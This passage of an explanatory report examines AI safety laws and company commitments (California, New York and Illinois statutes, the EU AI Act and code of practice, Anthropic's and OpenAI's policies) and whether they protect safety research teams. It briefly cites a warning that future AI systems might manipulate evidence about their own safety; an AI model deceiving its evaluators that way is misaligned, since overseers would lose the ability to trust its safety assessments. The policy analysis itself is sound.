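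State attorneys general enforce the laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Illinois requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and to send monthly updates to those who use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These rights may help a researcher fired for reporting a danger, but they don't stop a company from moving a team's members to other work.

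The law requires a developer to follow its published framework, so a promise in that document is much stronger than one in a voluntary policy, and riskier for the company to make. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its compliance framework is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding rules on models Anthropic uses internally.

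Congress could also replace the state laws. In November 2026 it was debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful developers' models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override much of state law, and Mowshowitz thought passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

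The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties concern models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

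### Staff, money and research

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Closest it comes to requiring staff, money or research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's board | An officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, apart from any part it adopts to comply with a law | Tests and safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator | Access for outside researchers |
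| White House accord | Nobody | Independent evaluators or auditors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through the board | Outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI's restructuring terms | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | A safety committee of directors |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State attorneys general | Risk assessments and, in Illinois, a yearly audit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | European Commission | "Appropriate" staff, money and computing power for managing risk |

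The European code comes closest to protecting a team. Companies that sign it agree to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The inclusion of computing power matters, given that Superalignment's requests for it were refused. But the code sets no minimum for these resources, and it covers the people who manage the risks of a company's models, who need not include anyone studying systems ten years away.

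In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that protecting its models from theft would take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. That figure covered security and closely related work. Version 3.4 of the policy gives no such figure for any kind of safety work. The current roadmap includes ambitious research projects, but these are also about security.

A duty to assess risk protects safety researchers who test new models much better than those who do long-range research, such as studying how to supervise systems too capable for people to check. Each release needs new tests, so a company that has to report will need somebody to run them. If it closes its testing team, it will have no risk assessment to publish with its next model, and an attorney general can act. Long-range research has no such deadline, so the company could close that team and still publish its next report on time with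 every section filled in.

The two kinds of work are connected because testing gets harder as models improve. Anthropic warns in its policy that future systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. A company that must assess such a system will need new methods, so a duty to report creates demand for long-range research. But that demand may come too late. When an assessor or a regulator rejects the old methods, the company may have only weeks before a planned release, and the research could take years.

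A ban on releasing or training a model without adequate safeguards would create that demand for safety research earlier. The company would know it could not sell a future model until it had solved certain problems, so even an executive with no interest in safety would have a commercial reason to pay for the research. Anthropic's old pledge worked this way as long as its leaders expected to keep it. Under the present policy, Anthropic can go on to the next model without solving those problems if a careless rival is close enough.
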